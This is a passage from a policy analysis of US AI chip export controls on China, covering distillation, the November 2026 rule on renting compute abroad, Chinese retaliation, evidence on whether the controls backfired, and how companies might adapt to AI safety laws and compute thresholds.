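Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, examined how Tencent powered its large model Hunyuan-Large with H20s, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. They argue that Tencent made up for weak hardware with better software and model design, and that such efficiency gains have eroded the advantage the controls were supposed to protect.

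One technique, called mixture of experts, divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Hunyuan-Large has 389 billion parameters but uses about 52 billion for each token, so it needs roughly an eighth of the calculation that a conventional model of the same size would need. Engineers can also store numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory, and schedule the work so that chips calculate while they wait for data from one another. DeepSeek used all three methods when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. It used the scheduling to compensate for the slow connections between chips that had made the H800 legal to export.

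Chinese companies can respond to the controls by using chips more efficiently, which mostly takes engineers' time and delays them by months. Export rules can do little to prevent this because much of the knowledge is public. But only part of this efficiency is a response to the controls. American companies use the same techniques to save money, and Chinese companies would have adopted many of them even with unlimited access to H100s.

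### Training on American models' answers

Distillation also reduces the need for chips, because a company can pay for an American model's answer once and train on it as often as it likes. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, and company and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times).

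In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with another OpenAI model to get 10,750 examples in two languages, then trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on them. In 2025, Alibaba's researchers used OpenAI models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A few thousand queries cost very little compared with a training cluster, and a small project could be finished in weeks.

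Distillation can't reproduce everything the original model can do, and training the copy still takes compute. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily will depend on other people's breakthroughs. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms and data mattered just as much. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and the documents can't settle the question because they show that companies distil but not how much worse their models would be otherwise.

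No export rule has closed this channel. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounts to theft, and American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators but got no firm commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. American labs can also find and block accounts that collect answers in bulk, but a blocked customer can open new accounts or go through a reseller. The labs have to sell answers to stay in business, so they can't cut off the supply as Washington can with chips. The threats may have had some effect on companies with a lot to lose. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use from organised collection.

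### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule aimed at three of these responses: renting abroad, diversion through third countries and the use of foreign chip factories. It took effect three days later.

The main provision covers data centres outside the US. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the receiving data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, according to the National Law Review article on renting. The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo.

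A limit of this size makes training hard but still allows smaller work. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At a typical 40% of peak speed, chips totaling 12 million TPP would take about two years to complete a run of that size.

A data-centre owner might respond by dividing its Chinese business among several sites, each just under the limit, much as Nvidia built chips just under earlier limits. To prevent this, the rule adds together "linked" data centres that share work, including those connected only digitally. Owners could still run separate sites that share no work. These would be of little use for training one large model but would work well for answering users' questions, and a Chinese company that moved that work abroad could free its chips at home for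 training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) already advises owners of several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers.

The officials who wrote the rule also expected customers to hide their identities. A chip seller must collect the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them, so that a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the seller is presumed to know about the forbidden use unless it can resolve the doubt. Nvidia and the server makers must therefore do much of the inspection. They have far more staff than BIS but also want to make the sale.

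A second provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (The National Law Review, 2026). Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. India, which C4ADS identified as a transit country, is not on the list, but BIS can add countries. The rule also removes two of the ways chip factories can show that a Chinese-designed chip is harmless.

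Data centres that already sell this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for owners who want Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for those content with the chips they already have.

BIS also asserts that much of this renting has been illegal since 2023, because the chips were "for an entity" in China. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable. If those claims stand, companies may hesitate to exploit the next gap in the rules, because officials could later decide that the rules had covered it from the start. But an owner who applies for a licence now may also be admitting to three years of violations, which is a reason not to apply.

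The limit doesn't cover data centres inside the US, so a Chinese company could rent computing there. That would probably be less worrying than renting in Malaysia, since American authorities could inspect the site or shut it down. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as video recommenders, is also exempt if the company files a notice. But the same chips can often train other models, so someone will have to check how they are used.

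Chinese companies were trying to secure capacity abroad before the rule appeared, according to a Reuters report from 12 November cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The slow drafting, the leaks and the 90-day grace period gave them much more time to prepare than the six-month delay that BIS had rejected for its first controls.

### Retaliation

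Beijing can also respond by hurting the US. This doesn't give Chinese companies any computing power, so it doesn't directly offset the controls, but the harm may lead Washington to weaken them, delay them or decide against the next one.

In December 2024 China banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban was widely seen as retaliation for the Biden administration's new chip restrictions. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. That step followed Trump's tariffs, so it should not be counted as an effect of the chip controls.

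The clearest exchange began at the end of September 2025, when the US extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, which had been an obvious way around the list. In October China announced much broader rare-earth controls. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), they applied to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a method the US had long used for chips. Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month and agreed to a truce in which each side shelved its new measure. The US suspended its subsidiaries rule for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025).

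The rule had lasted about six weeks. The truce also covered tariffs and other disputes, so China's rare earth restrictions may not be the only reason the rule was lifted. Still, retaliation seems to have removed a rule outright, while smuggling and redesign could only get around one. It also worked quickly, because China already refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths. However, restricting exports loses China sales and, over time, leads customers to look for other suppliers.

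The threat has not stopped every new control. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* cites American media reports that Trump put off tougher chip limits before visiting China in November 2026, and quotes him as not wanting to "insult China just before you get there". Yet BIS released the rule on renting chips the day he left. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. A week later the ministry extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban by two months, which suggests that it preferred to keep the ban as a threat rather than impose it.

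China has meanwhile drafted export controls on AI itself. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies to its control list, 23 of them in AI. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or safety. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold and only four had passed the parameter threshold. It also noted that developers could keep models just under 2 trillion parameters, or hurry to publish larger ones before the rule is final, because technology that is already public is exempt.

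It is doubtful that this is retaliation. The draft came a month before the American rule on renting, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The proposal also promises easier licensing for open-source models, which would help foreigners who use them. But the control list has given Beijing leverage over rare earths and batteries before, and it could do the same for AI. The list was still a draft in mid-November, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), though companies already have to register exports of the technologies on it, so officials will know who depends on them.

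China has suspended its broader rare-earth controls until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the tariff truce expires the same day. The deadline for data centres to license their Chinese customers comes more than five weeks later, so Beijing will have to decide whether to renew the truce before it knows how strictly Washington means to enforce the licensing rule.

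## Whether the chip controls backfired

Supporters of the chip controls say the policy slowed Chinese AI. Critics, including Nvidia, say it created a stronger competitor by giving Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips and use their existing ones more efficiently. Both claims could be true, since a company can lose years of progress and still end up less dependent on American suppliers. The controls backfired only if China's gain outweighs its loss, which depends on what the controls were meant to achieve.

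*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are about advanced AI and only incidentally about semiconductors. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, with Huawei holding about half the market. If CSIS is right, Nvidia's decline would count against the controls only if Huawei's customers ended up with better AI than Nvidia's chips would have given them.

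The chip controls have several possible aims, and they could succeed at one and fail at another. One is to keep American models ahead. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* points out that a lead can also mean running more AI, because a country with ten times the compute can put far more AI to work even if its rival's models are equally good. A second aim is to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities to anyone, including people with no connection to the Chinese government. A third is to make room for safety work, which a lead does only if American companies use it that way.

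### The controls of 2007

The best causal evidence comes from controls the US imposed fifteen years before the chip rules. In June 2007 the "China Rule" began requiring licences for certain products when American exporters knew, or should have known, that the products were for military use in China. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the way officials drew up the list. A 2006 draft covered 77 product categories, and officials dropped 18 after public comments and a review, leaving 59.

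The researchers compared Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with companies that had imported some of the 18 dropped products but none of the 59. A general boom in Chinese research would have shown up in both groups, so comparing them removes its effect and leaves an estimate of the rule's effect up to 2013.

Imports of the controlled products from the US fell by 89.5% of their earlier average, relative to the comparison group. Total imports of these products fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The importers responded by innovating, and so did the Chinese companies that made similar products and sold to them.

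| | Importers | Their Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | +49.1% | No clear change |
| All patent applications | +41.3% | No clear change |
| Patents related to controlled products | +65.1% | +361% |
| Other patents | +41.6% | No clear change |

The 361% increase is large because the suppliers had filed almost no such patents before. It comes to about 0.07 more applications per company a year, or roughly 90 a year across 1,321 suppliers. The tax records that identify the suppliers begin only in 2014, so the sample may favour companies that entered the business because the rule had opened a market for them.

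The evidence that importers increased R&D spending is weaker than the evidence that they increased patenting. When Liu and colleagues matched each importer with a company of similar size, growth and research history, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in R&D spending did not. They also checked whether companies were merely filing copies of foreign inventions, and found that patents the Chinese authorities later granted, which should exclude copies, rose as well.

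This is good evidence that companies cut off from foreign supplies respond by innovating, and that they start within a year or two, but it doesn't show that they ended up better off. The importers' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the new patents led to lasting gains in productivity.

Advanced AI chips may also be harder to replace than the products of 2007. A company that can't import a component can sometimes design another, but a substitute for Nvidia's chips also needs a factory to make it, and American and Dutch rules keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China too. Extra research will eventually help, but the engineers have to reproduce several industries at once.

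### Blacklisted companies and the flow of knowledge

The US also keeps a trade blacklist, the Entity List, which names individual companies. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, staff by 33% and total assets by 36% on average. The loss of revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, though the fifth-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020. Listing had no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, a measure of a company's ability to repay its debts.

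The finding about survival is weak because the sample includes only companies that reported their finances for at least three years after listing. Any that collapsed sooner are missing. The revenue figure could be too high because a listed company can move its business into a new company that isn't on the list, which Albertson and colleagues could not observe. The 149 companies averaged only about 640 employees before listing, so we can learn little about Huawei from them.

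Albertson and colleagues cite several other studies in which listed companies increased their research and patenting. Listed companies therefore typically seem to shrink but innovate more, which fits both the supporters' claim and the critics'.

Controls might also do harm by cutting China off from foreign knowledge. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, studied cross-border patent applications in 39,076 fields of technology from 2015 to 2020. They found no significant overall effect of US-China friction. It did damage in only a few fields, typically those that rely on basic science, where American strength is concentrated and China is already close behind. Their data end two years before the chip controls, and a patent application filed in another country is only a rough sign of what that country's engineers have learned.

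### Whether the controls made Chinese AI more open

If the chip controls encouraged Chinese companies to release their models' weights, the controls may have strengthened Chinese AI in a way that counts of chips and patents would not measure.

On GitHub, a code-sharing site, a developer who wants to modify a project makes a copy called a fork. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted forks of language-model projects in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip making, and export controls in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 in the activity they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 in the activity they classed as American.

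This is only an association, and the classification is crude. Jin and colleagues guessed where developers were from the time of day, and counted everything up to the hour beginning at 17:00 as Chinese. The "Chinese" part of the day therefore lasts 18 hours and, because GitHub's records use universal time, includes the European working day and the morning in New York. If interest in language models rose by the same percentage everywhere, the larger group would show the larger rise in the number of forks. DeepSeek also released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four events, and developers would have copied it whatever the US government had done. The comparison with other kinds of software rules out a general surge on GitHub, but not a surge of interest in language models.

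Chinese companies had other reasons to release their models openly. Government plans promoted open source before the chip controls, and free models attract foreign users who might not pay for a Chinese product. The controls may have reinforced the trend toward openness, because a Chinese developer who fears losing access to American systems has more use for a model that nobody can switch off.

The effect of the chip controls on safety could depend on the aim, because they could have preserved the American lead while speeding up the spread of dangerous capabilities. Suppose that without the controls, a Chinese company would have reached a dangerous capability 7 months after the leading American lab and sold access through its own servers, where it could block misuse. With the controls, it gets there 12 months after the American lab but publishes the model's weights. The Chinese government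 then gets the capability 5 months later, but a criminal group may get it years sooner. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it is the most plausible way the controls could have made the world less safe.

Open models also weaken the controls' effect on the ordinary use of AI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, notes that these models reduce the compute needed to use AI. Chinese factories can then use AI, and collect valuable data from it, without the most advanced chips. Controls that delay China's best model may therefore do little to delay its industry's use of AI.

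### How far behind China is

The US has far more AI hardware than China. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

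China can't close this gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's output would provide as much compute as about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

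Chinese companies therefore still depend on American technology. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that they have access to compute equivalent to 4.6 million H100s and will have the equivalent of 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it from American-designed chips. Such totals are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 2.8 million in April 2026 using two separate methods, but presented the figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

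Stronger evidence is the trouble that Chinese companies take to use American chips. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data to rented Nvidia servers over the internet could have taken months. Companies would be unlikely to do this, or pay smugglers, if Chinese chips were as good. They would almost certainly have more compute today if they could buy the chips they wanted.

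How much more AI compute China would have without the controls is uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more AI compute than China could make itself until 2028 or 2029. But much of the gap between American and Chinese compute would exist even with free trade. Heffernan cites projections that large American technology companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for the main Chinese ones.

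The gap between US and Chinese models is about six and a half months, much smaller than the gap in hardware. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China as level with the advanced democracies in models but far behind in semiconductors. Distillation partly explains why China is closer in models than in hardware, but Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that Chinese labs have also published real innovations.

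General test scores may also understate the gap between Chinese and American models in the most dangerous skills. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest American models. If the controls are meant to slow dangerous capabilities, that gap matters more than an average across dozens of tests.

### Predicting the lag once the channels close

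Renting is now restricted, and American labs are getting better at blocking distillation. An official might try to predict the new lag from the Institute for Progress's estimates that compute alone would put China 13 months behind and that distillation roughly halves that lag. 80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. Together, these figures imply that each fourfold difference in compute corresponds to about 6.5 months of lag.

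Renting supplies about 24% of China's AI compute. Without it, the American compute advantage would rise from 16-fold to about 21-fold, adding a little over a month to China's lag. Without renting or distillation, the lag would rise to about 14 months.

This prediction contains the mistake Lucas described, because the value of 6.5 months for each fourfold difference dates from when both channels were open. Once they close, Chinese companies have more reason to save compute, adapt their software to Huawei's chips or hide what they are doing, so the lag may be shorter than 14 months. It could also be longer, because the companies that make China's best models may depend on rented chips far more than average. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas data centres more heavily than other Chinese developers.

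The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from 26 November, said Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind schedule. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the new limits on renting could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas compute.

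These reports come from anonymous sources, and late releases are common in this industry. Moonshot's estimate also assumes a complete cut-off, but the rule allows some renting without a licence, and officials will consider applications for more. Zhipu was already adapting when the report came out. Three days earlier, it had released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says matches models with two to three trillion.

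If Moonshot's release interval doubled from six months to twelve, the effect on its lag would depend on how much each new model improved. If each model still came out as close to the American frontier as before, the average lag would grow by three months, because Moonshot's latest model would be six months old on average instead of three. But if each release brought only the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed. It would then fall a further six months behind every year, assuming American progress continued at the same pace. The reports don't indicate which is more likely.

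Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the gap between Chinese and leading American models would widen in the near term, but that the move to domestic hardware could later make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

### What China would have done anyway

Whether the controls created a stronger competitor depends on how strong China would have become without them. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* shows that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology, and a 2015 plan set targets for chipmaking equipment, including Chinese versions of the most advanced lithography machines before 2030. Naura, a leading equipment maker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone.

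CSIS found that research spending by Chinese equipment makers grew very fast both before and after the controls took effect, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the controls had caused a research boom, that growth should have sped up. China also came to dominate solar panels and became highly competitive in electric cars, where the US imposed no comparable controls, so it can build a strong industry without being provoked by an American ban. Those industries were easier to enter, though, so the comparison doesn't prove that controls would have held them back.

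The 2006 plan may also account for part of the increase in patents attributed to the 2007 controls. If its money went mainly to the militarily useful products that stayed on the American list, some of the extra patents would have appeared without the controls. This is less likely because private companies accounted for most of the increase and the two groups had not been diverging before 2007, but it remains possible.

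But American policy influenced Chinese plans. In April 2018 the US cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American chips, which shocked Chinese leaders. The following year the memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on it full time. YMTC was responding to controls it expected, as no significant American controls applied to it at the time.

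Anyone who compares China before and after October 2022 will therefore miss part of the effect. Work that YMTC began in 2019 would look like ordinary Chinese ambition, although fear of American controls prompted it. Stockpiling distorts the comparison in the other direction, because Chinese companies bought large amounts of foreign equipment and memory while they could, which made the controls seem weak at first. Epoch AI's model assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign memory by the end of 2026, so the restrictions may affect Huawei more in 2027 than in any earlier year.

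The controls could also help at first and backfire later. Suppose they make Chinese models lag five months further behind until 2031. They also help China build a better chip industry, so after 2031 the lag is three months shorter than it would have been without the controls. In that case, the controls will have helped if the most dangerous AI arrives before 2031 and backfired if it arrives later.

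The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* accepts much of this reasoning. It predicts very rapid AI progress before 2030, which would favour the US, but agrees that China would be in a strong position if that progress came only in the 2030s. It also says that strong enforcement, extended to equipment and components, could delay Chinese independence in chips until the late 2030s. The controls' long-run harm would then come later and might not outweigh their early benefit.

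### A verdict for each aim

The evidence so far suggests that Chinese companies have partly offset the controls' effect on the American lead. They have recovered a good part of what the controls took away through renting, smuggling, distillation and more efficient training. The controls would have reduced the lead only if the efficiency Chinese companies learned under pressure helped them more than free access to Nvidia's best chips would have. That is very unlikely, since American companies have made many of the same improvements without a shortage to force them.

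The evidence doesn't show whether the chip controls have slowed or sped up the spread of dangerous capabilities. Slower Chinese progress limits the spread, but any push towards open-weight models adds to it, and nobody has measured how much of China's openness the controls caused. The controls may have backfired in this respect even if the American lead has grown.

The controls have probably given American companies some extra months that they could use for safety work. But if the companies use those months to make their models more capable instead, the controls will have failed to advance safety work, without any response from China.

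The years after 2030 are the least certain. A good test will be how well Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. If one came within six months of the best American model, the controls would have lost most of their power to slow China. But China's plans from 2006 and 2015 suggest that it might have reached that point even without the controls.

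## AI safety laws and how companies adapt to them

AI safety laws mostly apply to companies that the US government can inspect, sue and fine, so they are harder to evade than export controls, which target foreign companies that it can seldom inspect. But companies can still do the least that a safety law requires, arrange their work so that the law doesn't apply to them, or campaign to change it. A safety law can also reduce safety even when every company obeys it.

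### How a weak standard can lower safety

The game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, has two players. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and puts an amount of safety $g$ into it. A specialist, such as a company that makes software for hospitals, adapts the model and can add a further amount $s$, so the finished product's safety is $g + s$. Customers pay $r$ for each unit of final safety. The developer gets a share $\delta$ of that revenue and the specialist gets the rest. Each pays for its own safety work, so their profits are

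$$\text{developer's profit} = \delta r(g+s) - c_0 g^2$$

$$\text{specialist's profit} = (1-\delta) r(g+s) - c_1 s^2$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ set how expensive safety work is for each.

The specialist moves last. Each extra unit of safety earns it $(1-\delta)r$, while the cost of the next unit rises with the amount it has already added. It stops when the two are equal, after adding $(1-\delta)r/2c_1$. The developer foresees this and adds $\delta r/2c_0$ by the same reasoning.

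Suppose revenue is 4 per unit of safety, the two companies split it equally, and each company's cost is the square of the units of safety it adds. Each then maximizes its profit by adding 1 unit, so total safety is 2 and each earns 4 − 1 = 3.

Now suppose a regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 1.6 and makes the specialist alone responsible. The product is already at 2, so the rule has no direct effect. But the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 1.6 even if the developer adds nothing. Doing all the work would cost the specialist 2.56, leaving it with 3.2 − 2.56 = 0.64, so it would stay in the market. The developer therefore spends nothing and earns 3.2 instead of 3, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

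Any floor between 1.5 and 2 has this effect. With a floor of $\theta$, a developer that adds nothing earns $2\theta$, which is more than the 3 it earns by carrying on as before only if $\theta$ is above 1.5. The specialist earns $2\theta - \theta^2$, which is positive as long as $\theta$ is below 2. If the floor is above 2, the product has to become safer than it was without the rule.

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
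|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| None | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| 1.2 | None | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

With floors on both companies, the product is safer and both earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't get this result by promising each other to add 1.2. Once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn 3.4 by adding only 1 and 3.36 by keeping its promise. The developer would then earn 2.96, so it wouldn't make the extra effort in the first place. A law that binds both companies solves this problem.

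Laufer and colleagues prove that these results hold in every game of this form where both companies get some of the revenue. A floor on the specialist just below the unregulated level of safety backfires, and a pair of floors slightly above what each company would do anyway makes both better off. In a later version of the paper, where the companies also invest in performance, regulation never backfires when it targets only the developer.

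The second result may explain why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. But a developer might ask for the wrong kind, because the table shows that it earns more under either floor on the specialist alone than under a floor on itself. AI companies have often argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI instead of the underlying models, and in this game they have a selfish reason to do so.

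### When the result applies to AI

A weak safety floor can backfire only if companies would have invested in safety without it. In the game, they invest because customers pay for safety. That is realistic for a hospital buying a tool that suggests drug doses. It is less realistic for the catastrophic risks that most laws on frontier models address, because the hospital gains almost nothing if the same model refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Developers have other reasons to prevent such misuse, including their reputations, but customer demand would produce little safety investment for a weak floor to reduce.

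The specialist must also be able to do the developer's safety work. In the game, a unit of safety is the same whoever adds it. A hospital-software company can check a model's answers and add warnings, but it can't easily remove dangerous knowledge from a model that someone else trained. If the company couldn't meet the safety floor alone, it would leave the market and the developer would lose its revenue, so the developer would have to keep doing at least part of the work.

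The two companies might also renegotiate. The specialist's profit falls from 3 to 0.64 in the example, so it has good reason to demand a larger share. If they chose the split that maximised their joint profit, the specialist would take about 60%, the developer would keep contributing, and safety would stay at 2. But a floor of 1.8 would still backfire. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 games with different floors and revenue shares, and found cases of backfiring under each of three standard bargaining rules. Renegotiation therefore seems to make backfiring rarer but not eliminate it.

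A safety floor can do more harm when the developer has more customers. Suppose the developer sells the same model to two identical specialists, one serving hospitals and one serving law firms. Each unit of its safety work now earns money from both products, so it adds 2. Each specialist adds 1, and both products reach 3. If the regulator sets a floor of 2.6 for hospitals alone, the developer does best by cutting its contribution to 1. The hospital product falls to 2.6, and the law firms' product, which the rule doesn't cover, falls to 2. Competition between developers would discourage this cut, because a specialist could switch to a rival whose model needed less extra work.

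Nobody has yet shown this kind of backfiring in a real AI market, and the main laws on frontier models put their duties on developers, the arrangement that doesn't backfire in the game. But Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that rules aimed further up the supply chain are blunter, since a duty on the developer affects harmless uses of the model as well as dangerous ones.

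A weak law could also do harm by making a stronger one less likely, if politicians conclude that they have dealt with the problem. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, MichaelDickens (2026) considers this risk and still expects weak laws to do modest good, partly because they can expose dangerous behaviour. He found the evidence on whether small steps lead to larger ones inconclusive. The most rigorous study he found, a 1983 review of experiments on whether people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a large one, had mixed results. He also warns that companies required to publish safety policies may deliberately write policies too weak to bind them. This takes little effort and is hard for a regulator to punish.

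### Compute thresholds

Regulators can't easily measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so several laws use training compute as a rough substitute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, such as additions or multiplications. The model's developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above it must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

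Engineers estimate the number of operations needed to train a model by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens, and then by 6. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's line. The largest Chinese training runs, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, fall between the two lines.

The simplest way to stay under a training-compute threshold is to train on slightly less data. A developer can also use a mixture-of-experts design, which takes fewer operations for the same number of parameters, or distil a small model from a large one. Letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers improves the results without adding to training compute. Another option is to modify someone else's model. The European Commission's guidance generally treats the modifying company as the developer of a new model only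 if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

There is no well-documented case of a developer using any of these methods to avoid an AI safety law. Developers rely more on distillation and longer reasoning than they once did, but for commercial reasons. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024, almost a year before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The shift to these techniques may mean that the thresholds capture less of what makes a model capable, but that would be a flaw in the measure rather than a response to the law.

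Deliberate avoidance would be hard to detect. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, economists found an unusual number of companies with 49. A similar cluster of AI models just below 10²⁵ operations would be suspicious, but there are far fewer models than French companies, and many developers keep their training compute secret.

The leading companies also have little reason to avoid the current laws. Nvidia designed chips to fall just under American export limits because it had billions of dollars in sales to protect. By contrast, SB 53's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, and it mostly requires disclosures, many of which the largest developers already made voluntarily. A company that kept its best model under 10²⁶ operations to avoid this paperwork would risk falling behind its competitors. The incentive to avoid the law is stronger for a smaller company near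 a threshold, and it would grow for everyone if lawmakers added expensive duties such as outside audits or a licence. Under the Lucas critique, good compliance with light rules is therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to heavy ones.

Lawmakers have prepared for some of these responses. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on other factors, such as its number of users and benchmark results. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. In 2025, New York's legislature extended its own bill to some models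 distilled from larger ones. China's draft export list from October 2026 covers models by parameter count or performance ranking as well as by training compute.

Extra criteria make a law harder to design around, but they also make it harder for an honest company to know whether the law applies. A threshold that officials can lower also gives developers less reason to spend money getting just below it, because they may soon have to comply anyway.

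Compute thresholds also need updating even when nobody is trying to avoid them. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after two years a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the new model would fall below California's threshold. SB 53's revenue test leaves another gap because a well-funded research company with little revenue can train an extremely capable model and still avoid the heaviest duties. The law counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid those duties simply by moving its research to a subsidiary.

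### From SB 1047 to the 2026 elections

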